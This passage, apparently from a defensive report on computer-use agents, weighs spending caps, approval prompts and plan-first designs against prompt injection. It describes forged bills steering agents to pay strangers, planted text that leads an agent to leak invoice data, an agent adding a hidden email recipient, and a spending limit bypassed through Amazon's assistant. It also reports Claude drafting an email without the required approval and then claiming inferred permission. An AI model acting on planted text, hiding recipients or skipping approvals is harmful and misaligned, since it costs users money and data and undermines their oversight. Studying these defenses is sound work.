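A spending cap limits how much money the agent can move, whatever the reason. With a cap of $100, a forged electricity bill for $95 still goes through, but a forged bill for $900 doesn't. The cap also means the user has to approve a genuine winter bill for $150.

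A spending cap has to cover the total as well as each payment. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested a version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard under which a user gives an agent a budget. The protocol's reference software added payments together only if the developer kept a running total and supplied it. Otherwise, two payments that were each below the budget both passed, even if their total exceeded it.

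Their own system asks the user for approval once an agent makes more than five changes or spends more than $200 in ten minutes. That rule alone would allow spending of up to $1,200 an hour, so the system also asks whenever a payment goes to a new recipient. For the electricity bill, the recipient rule matters more because it applies to the stranger's account however small the payment.

Where the cap operates also matters. Zenity's researchers got around the limit on Atlas's purchase button by having Amazon's shopping assistant place the order. A cap set by the bank, or a prepaid card with little money on it, would apply however the agent placed the order, and wouldn't depend on interpreting clicks, since the bank receives a payee and an amount. None of these pages reports how much money caps have saved, or how often people raise them after an interruption.

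### Confirmation before consequential actions

Asking the user to approve each payment or message should, in principle, stop any attack the user can recognise, but only if the user reads the request and it shows what is wrong.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals. Planted text had led the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asked to send that file to the auditor, in a request that showed no sign of the problem.

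Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

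People clearly made fewer mistakes when they had more information. It is uncertain whether stating the combined effect helps more than giving the same facts in a log, because the estimated difference ranges from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one unsafe request in four. If an agent asked ten times during a task, reading the fuller prompts would take over five minutes.

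These people also knew that their job was to judge requests, and half the requests were bad. A user who has approved 200 harmless actions in a row is likely to pay less attention. But many of the unsafe requests depended on earlier steps, and a bill payment to an unfamiliar account may be easier to spot.

Two papers offer some evidence of what happens when people get too many approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents working with users' files. In 80 of them, automatic approval played a part, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some users switched prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Neither paper reports how often users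 approve a request without reading it, which would be hard to measure because a click looks the same either way.

Developers can ask for approval less often by having the user approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that do this, although most of the prompts it found in commercial use show a single command on one line. This approach works well when the agent writes the plan before reading anything, because the user can check the plan before on-screen text can influence it. But the user would be approving "pay the account on the bill" before the user or the agent knew which account that was.

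The agent also shouldn't write the approval prompt. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers, since some products already use a model for this. In one case, the agent said it was emailing a report to the user's boss but had added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they received the agent's description but refused it when a separate program listed the actual recipients. Across all attacks, the refusal rate rose from 30% to 98%. With the more detailed version, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. No people took part, so these results are weak evidence of how users would respond.

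A program can list the recipients of an email tool's message because the tool receives them as separate values. When a screenshot agent sends an email or makes a payment, the program receives only a click on "Send" or "Pay", so the bank is better placed to write the confirmation prompt for a payment. European rules for remote payments already require that the payer see the amount and payee, and that the approval code work only for that payment. For the electricity bill, a prompt on the user's phone showing "new payee" would give the user a fair chance of catching the stranger's account, unlike a prompt showing only the name the stranger chose.

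Products don't always ask for approval when users expect them to. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. When they questioned this, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request.

Code can do some of this work. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files. When the monitor could block actions by itself, the share of attacks that led to a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. But the monitor tracks the agent's tool calls, so it would need another source of information about a screenshot agent's clicks.

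The table shows what each limit would do in the electricity bill task:

| Limit | What it blocks | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan written before reading | Any step missing from the plan, such as forwarding the tax return | A false payee, a misplaced click or a wrong branch | Claude repeated 28% of its successes on the first attempt |
| Logged-out or separate sessions | Use of accounts that the session can't reach | Misuse of the accounts it can reach | The user signs in and may have to split the task |
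| Site list | Redirection to the stranger's website | Planted text in the inbox and a wrong payment at the bank | The user maintains the list, and open browsing is impossible |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | A forged bill below it | Large genuine bills need approval |
| Confirmation | Payments the user recognises as wrong | 24% to 55% of unsafe requests in one study | 16 to 39 seconds per request, and some refusals of legitimate ones |

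### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to planning first is that many tasks depend on what the agent finds. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that a fixed plan may prevent an agent from finishing some tasks in a changing environment. The landlord's email to his tenant is a clear example, because a planner that can't read the email can't plan the steps it describes.

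Foerster and colleagues accept that their design can't do this, but they argue that such tasks are rarer than they seem. Most screen tasks use a few routines, such as opening a browser, dismissing a notice and finding a search box, and a good planner can prepare for all of them. Their results partly support this. But they also mention that many OSWorld tasks don't depend on outside content, so the benchmark may make the design look more capable than it is.

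In *SPA* (2026), a system for agents with text tools, the planner runs only once per request and learns nothing about the results, even if its plan fails the security check. Other designs let the planner work one step at a time but hide what the reading model finds. Foerster and colleagues tried this with Fides, a design from Microsoft. They had to let the planner receive yes-or-no answers so it could choose between branches. Their version solved 33% of the 60 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 42% for the fixed plan, and used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Because repeated yes-or-no questions could gradually reveal the contents of the screen to the planner, the team also had to limit how many it could ask.

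Seip and colleagues' masks let the planner look at the screen and respond to an unexpected menu or dialog. On one benchmark that they adapted, their agent completed 86.2% of the tasks, compared with 18.5% for the design by Foerster and colleagues, and no attack succeeded against their agent. Both used the open model Qwen3.8-27B. This is strong evidence that a planner doesn't have to be prevented from seeing the screen, although the comparison comes from the team that built the better-performing system. That system's safety also depends on the user's list of trusted sites and on correct masks.

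The covered screen still hides the landlord's steps unless the tenant has named him as a trusted contact. The agent could instead extract the steps, show them to the tenant and run them as a fixed plan once she approves. She would have to notice any bad step herself. This check would have the same weaknesses as confirmation prompts, but she would only have to do it once.

An agent can also do open-ended work with very little authority. Comparing holidays means reading pages by dozens of strangers, but it doesn't require the user's email or bank account. If a page misleads a logged-out agent, the user gets a bad recommendation. Once the user has chosen a holiday, they can start a separate, planned task to pay for it. This doesn't work for a request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the agent must decide what to do based on strangers' messages while it has access to the user's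 accounts.
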